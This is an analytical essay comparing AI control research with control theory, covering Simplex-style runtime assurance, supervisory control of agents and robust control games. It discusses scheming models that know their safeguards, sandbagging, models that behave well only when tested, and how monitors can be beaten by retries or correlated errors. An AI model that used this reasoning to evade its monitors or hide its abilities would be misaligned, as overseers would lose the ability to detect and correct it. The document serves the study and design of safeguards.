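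The important finding is the high failure rates, because the differences between the versions are too small to support firm conclusions. A gap of five points on 900 tasks is only about twice its standard error, if the runs are treated as independent samples. According to the appendix, the unprotected agent also had a time limit of 900 seconds and up to eight retries, while the protected agents had 600 seconds and five retries. Some of the apparent benefit of the add-ons could therefore come from having less time in which to fail. None of the three versions included a stop mechanism that the agent could not ignore, so the experiment shows that advisory safeguards are weak but does not test how well a binding one would work.

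Li and colleagues use no result from control theory. They give no equation for how an agent's state evolves and apply no test of reachability or stability, and none of their 51 references is a work of control theory. They name research on interruptible agents and AI control as the closest predecessors of their idea. They use "controllability" in its ordinary English sense, not for the property that the rank test checks.

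An engineer could still put one of their requirements in control theory's terms. Interruptibility would mean that, from every state the agent can get into, a stop signal brings it to a halt within a fixed number of steps. This is weaker than formal controllability because only one destination matters, but also more demanding because it must hold whatever the agent does after the signal arrives. Proving it for the agent's own reasoning would require a kind of model nobody has. Putting the stop outside the agent is easier, since a switch that cuts off access to files and tools works regardless of what the agent computes, as long as the agent can't reach the switch. Li and colleagues sketch a similar architecture, which passes every tool call through a separate layer that can block it, but they have not built it.

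## The case that AI control is a security practice with a shared name

Perrier would start from equations for the AI system, whereas AI control starts from an opponent. That difference could support the view that the shared word is a coincidence. But nobody appears to have argued at length that the two fields are unrelated, so the case has to rest on how AI control's proponents describe their own work.

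Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, comes closest to making this case. In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, Shlegeris (2025) told an audience of security specialists that he had looked for useful analogies in the safety engineering of bridges and chemical plants, the scheduling of coastguard patrols, books on staging and preventing coups, cryptography, and computer security. He found computer security, specifically its work on insider threats, by far the most relevant. He didn't mention control theory. The omission is weak evidence, because he didn't say he had considered control theory and rejected it, and the chemical plants whose safety engineering he looked at use many control loops.

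*At least it's an ethos?* (Recht, 2026), a set of notes for a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, describes AI and control theory as opposites in temperament. AI researchers build things and fix bugs as they appear, while control theorists want the mathematics first. Recht is writing about AI in general, though, and AI control fits neither description well. Its proponents want evidence of safety before deployment but don't expect that evidence to come from theorems.

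### An opponent who knows the safeguards

A scheming model that learned how its monitor worked could change its behaviour in response, whereas the machines in the server room cannot learn the cooling unit's rule, u = −0.5x, and adjust how much heat they give off. Researchers in AI control often assume that the model knows exactly which safeguards are in use and that all its copies can follow one coordinated plan.

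The first assumption has a precedent in cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle, named after a 19th-century cryptographer, requires a cipher to stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon phrased this as "the enemy knows the system". A cryptographer can't defend a design by saying the enemy probably won't think of the attack.

In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris argues for adopting such assumptions partly because they could be true. News reports and published papers about a company's safeguards can end up in a model's training data, and the company may teach the model about its internal software to make it more useful. The model might also notice some safeguards in operation, or guess which ones a sensible developer would choose. If the assumptions are false, little safety is lost, because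 a safeguard that works against a well-informed model also works against an ignorant one.

His other reason is that they make testing simpler. It is hard to measure how well a model could plan an attack on its safeguards, but easier to measure whether it can carry out a plan it is given. The red team therefore does the planning, with every advantage, and the test covers only whether the model can carry out the plan. Shlegeris hoped regulators could turn this into a standard that developers would find hard to game.

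Shlegeris has become less enthusiastic about these assumptions, mainly because he doubts that AI companies will produce safety arguments that outsiders can check. He now thinks that about half of AI control research should make them. They can also lead to absurd results. In one project, researchers needed a numerical routine running on graphics processors to find the model's best strategy, which no model could plausibly have worked out unaided. Still, Shlegeris knew of no other assumption nearly as principled.

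### What a model could do

Redwood Research defines control in terms of what a model is able to do, because evidence about its inclinations is easy to fake. Redwood points out that any good behaviour researchers observe might come from a scheming model trying to look aligned. Shlegeris compares this to asking job applicants whether they are spies. Redwood expects models' trustworthiness to become harder to verify as they get better at recognising tests.

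A model can also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. Researchers can partly counter this by training the model on the task and seeing how good it gets, because rewarding success makes it harder for the model to keep pretending. The training can also teach the model a new skill, so the test may overstate the danger, but in a safety test that is better than understating it. Redwood knew of no comparable test for whether a model is scheming. According to *ControlConf 2026*, the most valuable thing about AI control is that it turns safety into a question about capabilities, which experiments can answer more easily.

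A model's inclination still matters in one decision, which is whether to trust the model. Redwood Research lists this decision among the messiest parts of the method.

A control engineer's equation, by contrast, describes how the plant will respond to each input. The equivalent for a language model would be a description of how it will behave, which Redwood advises developers not to rely on. But an engineer can treat disturbances much as Redwood treats models. She might assume that the heat from the machines stays between −1 and 1, without assuming which values are more likely, and design for the worst case in that range. The focus on capability therefore separates AI control from the control of a well-understood plant, but not from all of control theory.

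### No equations for the model's behaviour

Redwood Research proposes that tests of control should treat the model as nearly a black box. A safety argument may rely on the model's inability to do something, but not on its internal structure or on how its training carries over to new situations, because researchers could be wrong about both if the model is a schemer. Perrier proposes almost the reverse, using interpretability findings to choose state variables. Under Redwood's rule there is no state to estimate, so the rank tests can't be applied.

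AI control does use some mathematics. The search for the model's best strategy was a problem in game theory, and Jonathan Bostock's proposal at ControlConf would make the field more formal. But these calculations describe the rules and stakes of the game between the teams, and don't predict the model's next output from its last one the way the server room's equation predicts the next temperature.

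### Proof and red-team evidence

A proof in control theory can cover cases that nobody has tried. Suppose the server room must never be more than 5 degrees above its target. Let h(x) = 5 − x, which is the distance left to the limit. Engineers call a function like this a *control barrier function* if the controller always has an action available that keeps h from falling below zero. The engineer's equation says that the machines add one degree a minute, but she wants to allow for two. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) states the condition that her controller has to meet at every step:

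h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(x).

Here c is a safety margin for errors in the equation, and γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how quickly the room may approach the limit. With c = 1 and γ = 1, the condition requires the predicted temperature to be at most 4. If the real temperature is never more than one degree above the prediction, it is at most 5. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a room that starts within the limit stays there.

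The proof fails if the equation is too far off. If more machines are installed and heating rises to three degrees a minute, a room predicted to be at 4 degrees reaches 6. The proof also fails if the cooling unit is too weak. From 5 degrees, the equation predicts 5.5 without cooling, so the unit has to remove at least 1.5. If it can remove only 1, no available action meets the condition.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, complains that robotics researchers often skip this second check. They assume a safe controller exists and use that assumption to prove the robot is safe, which is circular. Kim's extreme example is an object at a wall, moving into it at the speed of light. No controller with limited force can prevent the collision, yet a researcher who assumed a safe controller exists would conclude that the object is safe.

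Even the margin c needs evidence from outside the proof. The controller can measure a prediction's error only after it has acted, so at each step it must rely on past errors. Errors can also matter more than expected. Recht recalls a famous example by the control theorist Doyle, in which combining optimal feedback with an optimal estimate of the state, as in Perrier's toy model, makes the system exceptionally fragile when the model of the plant is slightly wrong. Recht concludes that real robustness comes from engineering expertise, including years of simulation and pilot programmes, which means that control engineers also depend on tests.

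The evidence for AI control comes almost entirely from tests. Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability q of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The researchers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. Ten clean trials would give an upper limit of 26 per cent, and a hundred would give 3 per cent. Kim says that robotics demonstrations often stop between ten and a hundred trials, and that a system nobody has proved safe could succeed a million times and still fail on the next trial. A million clean trials would still leave an upper limit of about three in a million.

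The 1 per cent limit applies only to the behaviour that the researchers sampled. If all 300 attempts used one kind of attack, the limit does not apply to a better kind. Watching 300 ordinary tasks instead would not help. A model that attacks once in 10,000 tasks has a 97 per cent chance of completing 300 without attacking, and a model that recognises tests might never attack during one. Red teams avoid this problem by having the model attack whenever the plan calls for it, so the result measures how often attacks succeed, regardless of how inclined the model is to attack.

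A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt can also improve its odds by trying repeatedly. If its failures go unnoticed, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is nearly 10 per cent. But if every failure gets the model caught and shut down, it can't try again, and its chance stays at 1 per cent. This gives Redwood another reason to count catching the model as a win.

The result is a safe guide only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as a scheming model would be. Redwood Research thought this was achievable for the first AIs that could substantially reduce the risk from their successors, but not for arbitrarily powerful ones. Human red teams have more time to think than the model, know more about the safeguards, and can fail and try again.

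Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* is less confident. Its author had worked with Shlegeris and the UK AI Security Institute on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He had once imagined that a red team, a safeguard and some computing power would yield a reliable limit on risk, but he gave up this idea after seeing how many judgment calls each step involves. For example, the test tasks may be useless if a real schemer would act over a longer period than researchers can simulate. He doubts that experiments can settle all such questions, and expects much more uncertainty once AI systems approach the level of top human talent.

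Both kinds of evidence are therefore conditional, because the proof depends on the engineer's description of the plant and the red-team result depends on the researchers' assumptions about the opponent. The engineer's description is easier to check, since she can measure the heat from the machines and the strength of the cooling unit. Nobody can measure how much better the best undiscovered attack is than the ones the red team found. This is a good reason to judge safety claims in the two fields separately, even if the fields turn out to share some designs.

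### "Control" and "oversight"

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) tried to clarify the terms "oversight" and "control". They were concerned that laws and standards, including the EU AI Act, rely on these terms without clearly defining them. Their review begins with management research, where control includes the power to act directly and oversight means watching what others do.

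For AI, they define control as technical or operational measures, taken before or during a system's use, that are meant to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, correct them, or give people incentives to avoid them. Under these definitions, a rule that keeps a program out of certain files is control, and an audit of last month's logs is oversight. As with the output filter in the *Singapore Consensus*, a measure's category can depend on where one draws the system's boundary.

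Manheim and Homewood say that their "control" follows the term's use in control theory. The fit is loose, because their examples include sandboxes and fixed rules, which can work without measuring anything. They are closer to control theory when they list what technical control requires, such as a fully specified environment and sufficient observability. They also write that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. In the technical sense, it requires only the first, because the rank test for controllability uses A and B alone. The result for a room would be the same with or without a thermometer.

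Manheim and Homewood say their definition of control covers AI control only in part. Blocking a suspicious output before anyone uses it counts as control, while red-teaming and software that detects anomalies and alerts a person count as oversight. The definitions thus separate AI control's safeguards from the tests that justify them. Manheim and Homewood also list adversarial bypass, alongside gaps in the specification, as one way technical control can fail, whereas Redwood's whole method starts from that threat. Their paper gives only limited support to the view that the shared name is a coincidence. It finds a real overlap between the fields, but places red-teaming, where they differ most, outside "control".

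### Where the security analogy stops

Shlegeris himself doesn't think AI control will follow entirely from existing security work. A company normally assumes it employs a few spies, but a developer has to allow for every copy of a model scheming. The developer also controls everything the model receives and can inspect everything it produces, whereas a company's spies can go home and meet their handlers. This makes the developer more like an engineer with known inputs and measured outputs than a head of security, although the outputs may not reveal whether the model is scheming.

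The main objection to the security view is that control engineers study attackers too. Perrier counts game-theoretic methods for adversarial settings as part of control theory, and the security of control systems is a research field. If these methods work against an AI model that plans around its monitor, the presence of an opponent no longer separates AI control from control theory. AI control would still differ because it lacks equations for how the controlled system responds to each player's moves, which even game-theoretic control needs.

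## Runtime assurance: where the two designs match

On the third view of how the two fields relate, AI control resembles runtime assurance much more than it resembles a thermostat. In runtime assurance, engineers want to run a machine that could hurt people with a controller that nobody has managed to verify. A thermostat is a poor model for AI control because its designer trusts the controller and worries about the room.

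### The Simplex architecture

The classic design grew out of a problem with factory software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had found a way to improve a product's yield and quality. The line manager persuaded the company not to install it because the technician who had written the control code was gone, and the last attempt to modify that code had shut down the whole process.

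Majority voting among several copies of the software would not have helped. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority, any bug in the new version controls the plant. Sha and colleagues proposed using controllers that may behave quite differently as long as they meet the same safety requirements. They compare this to an aircraft, where the pressurised cabin and the oxygen masks can each keep the passengers alive.

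The result was the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers upgrade a control system while it is running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies it to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha later generalised the idea. In a dissertation supervised by Sha, Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

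Simplex has three parts. A *high-performance controller*, which nobody has verified, normally runs the plant. A *safe controller* is simple enough to verify and often does little more than stop the plant. A *monitor* tracks the plant's state and switches to the safe controller before the plant reaches a state from which the safe controller could not recover. The monitor can switch back once the danger has passed, but the designer must ensure that switching back and forth doesn't make the plant unstable.

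Engineers now use the design for controllers that contain neural networks. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues treat the neural network as untrustworthy by definition. They tested the design on a small rover and on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. For the pendulum, they calculated a region of states from which the safe controller would rebalance the pole, and the monitor switched to that controller at the edge of the region. The rover faced hazards that are hard to model with equations, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both cases they ran the neural network in a separate virtual machine, so that a fault or an intruder there could not reach the monitor.

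### A braking car

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle on a straight road. An unverified controller operates the pedals, and the engine can accelerate the car at no more than 3 m/s². The fallback brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. Every 0.1 seconds, a monitor measures the speed and the gap to the obstacle, and either leaves the unverified controller in charge until the next check or switches to the fallback.

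The monitor has to allow for the worst the controller could do before the next check, which is to accelerate as hard as possible. The car would then travel

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m

and reach 20.3 m/s. Braking to a stop from that speed takes

20.3² / (2 × 5) = 41.209 m.

The total is 43.224 m, so at 20 m/s the monitor must switch away from the unverified controller by the time the gap shrinks to that distance.

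If the gap is 43.3 m at one check, the controller stays in charge for another tenth of a second. If the car accelerates fully during that time, the gap at the next check is 41.285 m and the speed is 20.3 m/s. The monitor then switches controllers, and the car stops about 8 centimetres from the obstacle.

For any speed v, maximum acceleration a, braking rate b and checking interval T, the monitor's condition is

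gap ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b.

If the car passes this check, the fallback can still stop it at the next check, whatever happens in between. The monitor then applies the same test and either lets the car continue or brakes. By repeating this argument for every check, the engineer proves that a car that starts with enough room never hits the obstacle.

The proof does not depend on how the unverified controller works or what its goal is. The same 43.2 m applies to a random-number generator, a badly trained neural network and a program written to cause a crash, provided that none of them can tamper with the sensors, the monitor or the brakes. That condition matters in practice. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended Simplex to deal with security attacks after the Stuxnet worm had shown that industrial control systems were vulnerable.

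Because the monitor has no information about the controller, it must switch earlier than it otherwise would, though in this case only slightly. Braking immediately from 20 m/s takes 40 m, and the monitor switches 3.2 m before that point. If it checked only once a second, it would have to switch at 74.4 m.

Not knowing how well the car brakes would be a much bigger problem. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a car that had just passed the check at 43.3 m could hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof also covers only collisions. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most work of this kind concentrates on vehicle safety and not on whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.

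### Matching the parts

In AI control, the untrusted model corresponds to the unverified controller in runtime assurance, and the plant is whatever the model acts on, such as a codebase or a company's computer system. These roles are easy to confuse because attempts to apply control theory to AI often make the model the plant. Perrier's toy model steers a neural network with training updates, and Bhargava and colleagues steer one with prompts.

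| Part of the design | Braking example | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | the car and the road ahead | the codebase or computer system |
| Unverified controller | the program operating the pedals | the untrusted model |
| Monitor | the check on speed and gap | the trusted model's suspicion rating and the rule for acting on it |
| Fallback | braking | blocking the output, or using a trusted model's or a person's work instead |
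| What must not happen | a collision | an outcome the developer has defined as unacceptable |
| Worst case | full acceleration | the best attack the red team can find |

Engineers who use Simplex have no equations for the unverified controller's behaviour, so the lack of equations for an AI model's behaviour is a weaker reason to treat AI control as a separate field. Redwood Research's rule that a safety argument should treat the model as nearly a black box is therefore ordinary practice in runtime assurance, where one variant is called Black-Box Simplex. Runtime assurance also shares Redwood's focus on capability, since the figure of 3 m/s² describes what the car can do and the monitor works without an estimate of how likely the controller is to do it.

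Trusted editing resembles a safety filter, which changes a proposed action instead of handing over control. A filter built on a control barrier function, like the one for the server room, typically makes the smallest change that keeps the plant within its limits. A trusted model that revises another model's code has no such exact limits, but in both designs one component proposes an action and another corrects it.

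The two designs match less closely when the developer replaces the untrusted component. Simplex was designed to make such replacements routine. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that the safety case should attach to the gate, not the component behind it, so that engineers can retrain or replace that component without repeating the safety argument. In AI control, a new model requires a new evaluation, because what a model can do to a computer system depends partly on its skill, whereas the engine limits every program that might drive the car.

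### Where the match fails

In Simplex, engineers choose a simple fallback because they can prove how it will behave, whereas in AI control, developers choose a weak model as the trusted one because it is unlikely to be scheming. The weak model is still a neural network, and nobody has proved that it will recognise a dangerous change to a codebase.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tests a safeguard for AI agents that administer cloud systems, using held-out examples from a set of 500 scenarios. A panel of models votes on each change an agent proposes, and a software gate carries out the change only if the panel approves it.

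| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, checking its own work | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of models of one class | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models with different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel drawn from one class of model did no better than a single model, because its members tended to make the same mistakes. Sha and colleagues had seen the same problem with copies of factory software, which offer no protection against an error in their shared design. Diversity helped a great deal, but when He and Yu simulated a diverse panel whose errors were completely correlated, it approved 8.4 per cent of unsafe changes. The gate can guarantee that the panel voted, but not that it voted correctly. The rates in a real system could differ, because the scenarios came from templates and the labels were based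 on rules that He and Yu had defined.

Such errors also become more likely to let a dangerous proposal through when the untrusted model can try again. If a monitor wrongly admits 5 per cent of dangerous proposals, Wan and colleagues put the chance that at least one of ten gets through at about 40 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. They conclude that statistically screening proposals one by one "is not a gate". The braking monitor avoids the problem because it allows the controller to act only when every action open to it is safe, so trying again doesn't help the controller. AI control partly addresses the problem by shutting down a model after catching it, but this works only if the monitor can tell an attack from an honest mistake.

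Harm to a codebase also has no measured boundary. Sha and colleagues define a *safety margin* as the shortest distance between the states in which a plant operates normally and those in which it does damage, such as the distance to the edge of a cliff. For a system that moves in discrete steps, they count the hazardous states it must pass through before it does damage. A childproof medicine bottle has one such state, in which somebody has pushed the cap down but not yet turned it. Changing one character of code can make a secure program insecure, with no intermediate state for a monitor to detect. A suspicion rating of 7 out of 10 records a model's opinion of an output and doesn't measure how far the system is from harm.

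Runtime assurance can work for software too. If a program needs a sorted list, an unverified routine can do the sorting, and a few lines of verified code can then check that the result is in order and contains exactly the original items. If the check fails or the routine takes too long, a slow but proven method sorts the list instead. The final list is correct even if a hostile programmer wrote the unverified routine. This works because "sorted" has an exact definition and checking is easier than sorting, but nobody has a comparable check for whether an arbitrary program is free of backdoors.

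The same action may also be safe in one situation and disastrous in another. He and Yu describe an agent that has to free disk space. It finds a backup folder named "active", misreads the name, and deletes the only copies that could restore the database. The agent had permission to run the command, which would have been harmless if the folder had held old files.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit for such cases. Let α be the probability that the monitor admits the action when it is harmful, and β the probability that it refuses the action when it is harmless. Let δ, a number from 0 to 1, measure how well the monitor's evidence distinguishes the two situations. Then

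α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the evidence looks the same whether the deletion is harmful or harmless, δ is zero, and a monitor that admits the harmful deletion at most 5 per cent of the time must refuse the harmless one at least 95 per cent of the time. A cleverer monitor faces the same limit unless it has better evidence. Simplex avoids the problem because Sha and colleagues assume that the plant's states are observable. A developer can sometimes make the relevant facts observable too, for example by labelling the backups clearly, but can't do this for every fact that could make a command dangerous.

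Finally, a fallback can't undo some actions. The car approaches the obstacle gradually, and braking at the last check still prevents a collision, but deleting the only backups takes a moment and leaves a fallback nothing useful to do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) places irreversible consequences at the tool-call interface, where an agent's output becomes an action in the outside world. Before that point, the output is text that the developer can throw away. The monitor therefore has to check each consequential action before it happens instead of waiting for the system to approach a limit. The usual fallback is then to do nothing, which is safe for most proposed deletions but may not be if the agent is halfway through moving a database.

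### Supervisors that disable events

The branch of control theory that studies *discrete-event systems* suits such step-by-step decisions better than braking distances do. These systems change when something happens, such as a part arriving on a production line or a manager giving an approval. In the theory of supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham founded, a supervisor can only disable certain events and doesn't choose which of the others happens next. The events it can disable are called *controllable*, which is a separate sense of the word. A machine breaking down, for example, is uncontrollable.

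*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to language-model agents. The agent's tool calls are controllable, because software between the agent and its tools can refuse them. The results of those calls, the decisions of human staff and outside incidents are uncontrollable. The supervisor must keep the system out of any state from which uncontrollable events alone could lead to a forbidden one.

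One of their examples is an agent that releases new software. Suppose a release must never go live after an incident has frozen releases, and that a rollout finishes by itself once it has started. Engineers can work out what to allow by starting from the forbidden state and going backwards:

1. They rule out any state in which a release has gone live during a freeze.
2. They rule out a rollout in progress during a freeze, because the rollout could finish at any moment.
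3. They rule out a rollout in progress even without a freeze, because an incident could bring one about.

The supervisor must therefore refuse to let any rollout start. This is safe, but the company can never release anything. Gu and Zhu conclude that safe deployment requires a step that the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout has started. With a two-phase rollout, the supervisor can allow the first phase and refuse the second if an incident occurs in between.

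The theory also requires that the agent can always finish its task, if only by handing it to a person. Among the supervisors that meet both requirements, there is always a *maximally permissive* one, which refuses an action only if all the others must refuse it too. Researchers in AI control also look for safeguards that block as little useful work as possible, but they have to compare candidates by experiment.

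Gu and Zhu represent permissions as marks that an action uses up. Each human approval adds a mark and each deployment removes one, so the number of unspent approvals is

approvals given − deployments made,

and the software refuses any deployment that would make this negative. An ordinary "approved" flag would let the agent deploy again and again on one approval. Nor does it matter how persuasively the agent words its request, or whether an attacker has planted instructions in something it read. The guarantee covers every possible sequence of proposals, as the braking proof covers every possible use of the pedals.

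The proof is about a model of the system, and it applies to the real system if four assumptions hold. The model must match the real system at the start, or it might contain an approval that nobody gave. Each real action must match the one the model records, or a command that deletes the production database could be recorded as one that deletes a test copy. The list of forbidden states must include every dangerous state. No action or outside event may bypass the software, as would happen if the agent could call the deployment service directly. These conditions are demanding, but engineers can work on each without understanding the language model.

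The guarantee doesn't cover the content of the actions. Gu and Zhu state that their supervisor doesn't decide whether a permitted action is malicious, and that an approved patch could contain a backdoor. Their method controls which actions an agent takes, in what order and how often. Trusted monitoring is also meant to catch dangerous content, but the theory doesn't prove that it will.

Language models also differ from the machines the theory was made for. A disabled event on a production line doesn't occur, but an agent whose action is disabled receives an error message and may propose something else, which requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu prove that the maximally permissive supervisor can require arbitrarily more of these calls than a stricter one, because allowing an early step may lead the agent into a long series of refusals.

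### The pattern without the guarantee

Several other papers from 2026 adapt the Simplex pattern to language models and acknowledge what their versions lack. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) test the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. The model proposes an action, and an independent program checks it against the plant's procedures, the limits of the model's authority and a simulation of the consequences. They write that the framework "does not inherit the formal safety guarantees" of a verified system, since it evaluates advice and doesn't switch controllers in a running plant. He and Yu also compare their voting panel to Simplex, but say that the panel's safety judgements are probabilistic and depend on how well they have calibrated the models.

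*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) claims that no single layer of safeguards is adequate for language-model agents and calls for three separately certified layers. It uses "guarantee" to mean a bound on the probability that a requirement holds, rather than a deterministic proof. Such a bound can be useful, but somebody has to estimate the probabilities, and the estimates may not hold for behaviour that nobody has sampled.

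*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) says that applying Simplex to language-model agents is "non-trivial" because their failures come from deviations in probabilistic reasoning, not from hardware faults or explicit errors in logic. The conclusion is right, but the reason is doubtful, because the braking monitor works equally well whether a faulty chip, a coding error or bad reasoning makes the car accelerate. Simplex is hard to apply to these agents because the monitor needs a definition of harm that it can check, and the fallback needs a safe action that is still available.

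Physical machines often provide both, even when a language model is involved. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for engineering and operating equipment such as spacecraft. Learned agents make proposals, a rules engine accepts or rejects them, and a validated algorithm, such as one for avoiding collisions, serves as the fallback. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also plan to use Simplex for vehicles and drones. They think the size of large models and the difficulty of stating what a correct one would do severely limit direct verification. They would concentrate proofs on the parts that engineers can specify, including the safe controller.

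Even a verified fallback for each controller may not be enough when several controllers share a plant. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, reviewed AI control of telecommunications networks, where one program might reduce capacity to save energy while another relies on that capacity to increase throughput. Each decision can be acceptable alone but harmful in combination with the other. They found no existing runtime assurance method for such combinations. Coding agents that work on the same codebase could interfere with one another similarly, without any of them scheming.

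## Disturbances and adversaries: whether a guarantee survives a hostile component

The case for treating AI control as security rests on a contrast between disturbances, which have no plan, and adversaries, which do. Norbert Wiener drew a similar contrast in a passage that *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes, asking whether the disorder that scientists struggle against is an "Augustinian" devil or a "Manichaean" one. The Augustinian devil is stupid, being only the absence of order, while the Manichaean devil is an opponent at poker who will readily bluff. If control theory handled only the Augustinian kind, its guarantees would be no use against a scheming model.

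Some guarantees in control theory survive a hostile component. The braking proof holds even for a program written to cause a crash, and control theorists have studied games against an opponent since the 1960s. But these guarantees always depend on some limit on the opponent, such as how hard it can push or how many sensors it can corrupt. A developer has to find out whether any such limit holds for an AI model.

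### Robust control as a game

Suppose a saboteur in the server room can add or remove up to one degree a minute, so d can be anything between −1 and 1. He can read the thermometer and knows the cooling unit's rule, u = −kx.

Knowing this doesn't help him when the gain is 0.5, because the 1.67-degree bound already covers every disturbance in that range. His best plan is to heat at full power all the time, as the machines did.

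With a gain of 1.5, the saboteur can do more damage than the machines did. The state now follows x(t+1) = −0.6x(t) + d, so the cooling unit overcorrects. The saboteur makes each overshoot larger by cooling the room when it is too warm and heating it when it is too cold. The swings grow towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 degrees.

| Gain k | Error under constant heat (d = 1) | Largest error the saboteur can sustain |
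|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 2.5 |

Of these four gains, 1.5 is the best against constant heat but the second worst against the saboteur. The best against the saboteur is 0.9, and no other rule can do better against him, because he acts after seeing what the cooling unit does and can always leave the room at least one degree from the target.

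Engineers who work on robust control often design for an imagined opponent like this one. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, study a plant that follows

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Gw(t),

where w is the disturbance and G describes where it acts. At each step, the controller chooses u to keep the total cost low, and the opponent then chooses w to make it as high as possible. The cost counts both deviations from the target and the effort of correcting them. The opponent has a budget, α, for all N steps of the game:

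|w(0)|² + |w(1)|² + … + |w(N−1)|² ≤ α.

The opponent's best move depends on the current state and on how much of the budget is left. A saboteur with a budget of 4 could give the server room four shocks of one degree or a single shock of two degrees. If the gain is 0.5 and the room starts at its target temperature, the four shocks would push the room 1.62 degrees off target and the single shock 2 degrees.

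If the game never ends, it becomes *H-infinity control*, a standard form of robust control. *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) points out that the opponent in H-infinity control uses a policy to choose the disturbance based on the current state, rather than at random.

This way of thinking is older than most of the security literature. Mannini and Rawlings trace it to the 1940s, when Bulgakov asked how far a series of bounded inputs could push a system off course. Other researchers turned his problem into a game in the early 1960s, but a complete solution was hard to find even for linear plants. Mannini and Rawlings offer a solution that works from any starting state over a fixed number of steps. The best rule is the ordinary linear one from H-infinity control when the system is near the target, and a nonlinear one when it is further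 away.

### Why a model's possible actions give no useful bound

To play this game, an engineer needs to know the set of possible disturbances. In one sense, a developer knows this set for a language model, because she can describe every text it could produce. The set is finite for texts of a given length: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

The engineer's bound limits the effect of a disturbance. She knows that one degree of heat warms the room by one degree, so she can choose a controller that handles the worst case. But the developer's set of possible texts includes commands that would destroy the plant immediately, so its worst case is the outcome the developer wants to prevent. To make the set useful, the developer would have to remove the harmful texts, and recognising them is the original problem.

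She can't get the bound by observation either, because a scheming model might hold back while she is watching.

Mannini and Rawlings also assume, for mathematical convenience, that the controller can push in every direction the disturbance can. They leave relaxing this assumption to future work. It holds in the server room, where heating and cooling both act on the temperature. It would be hard to satisfy for an AI agent with access to secrets, because no later action can make a published secret private again.

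Permissions can create a usable bound for some tasks. Suppose an agent issues refunds, and the payment software allows at most ten a day of at most £50 each. However hostile the agent is, it can pay out no more than £500 a day in refunds. The cap works like the one-degree limit on the saboteur, because the harm can be measured, here in pounds, and something outside the agent enforces the limit.

### Corrupted sensors

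Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, object that robust control generally treats disturbances as natural and bounded. The game-theoretic work shows that disturbances need not be natural, but the objection about bounds is fair, because someone who takes over a thermometer can make it report any temperature.

Fawzi and colleagues therefore put a limit on the number of corrupted sensors instead of on the size of their errors. The measurements are

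y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t),

where e contains one entry for each sensor. An honest sensor's entry is always zero, while a corrupted sensor's entry can be any number at any time. The engineer doesn't know which sensors are corrupted. She assumes only that there are at most q of them and that they stay the same throughout.

Suppose an engineer measures a room's temperature with three thermometers, knows that at most one is corrupted, and gets readings of 20, 20 and 35. If the true temperature were 35, two thermometers would be wrong, so it must be 20. With only two thermometers, reading 20 and 35, she couldn't tell which was wrong, so she needs at least three to tolerate one corrupted thermometer.

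*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) defines a system as *s-sparse observable* if it remains observable after losing any s of its sensors. In general, an engineer can recover the state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The three thermometers meet this condition for q = 1 because removing any two leaves one that can still measure the temperature, whereas removing two from a pair would leave none.

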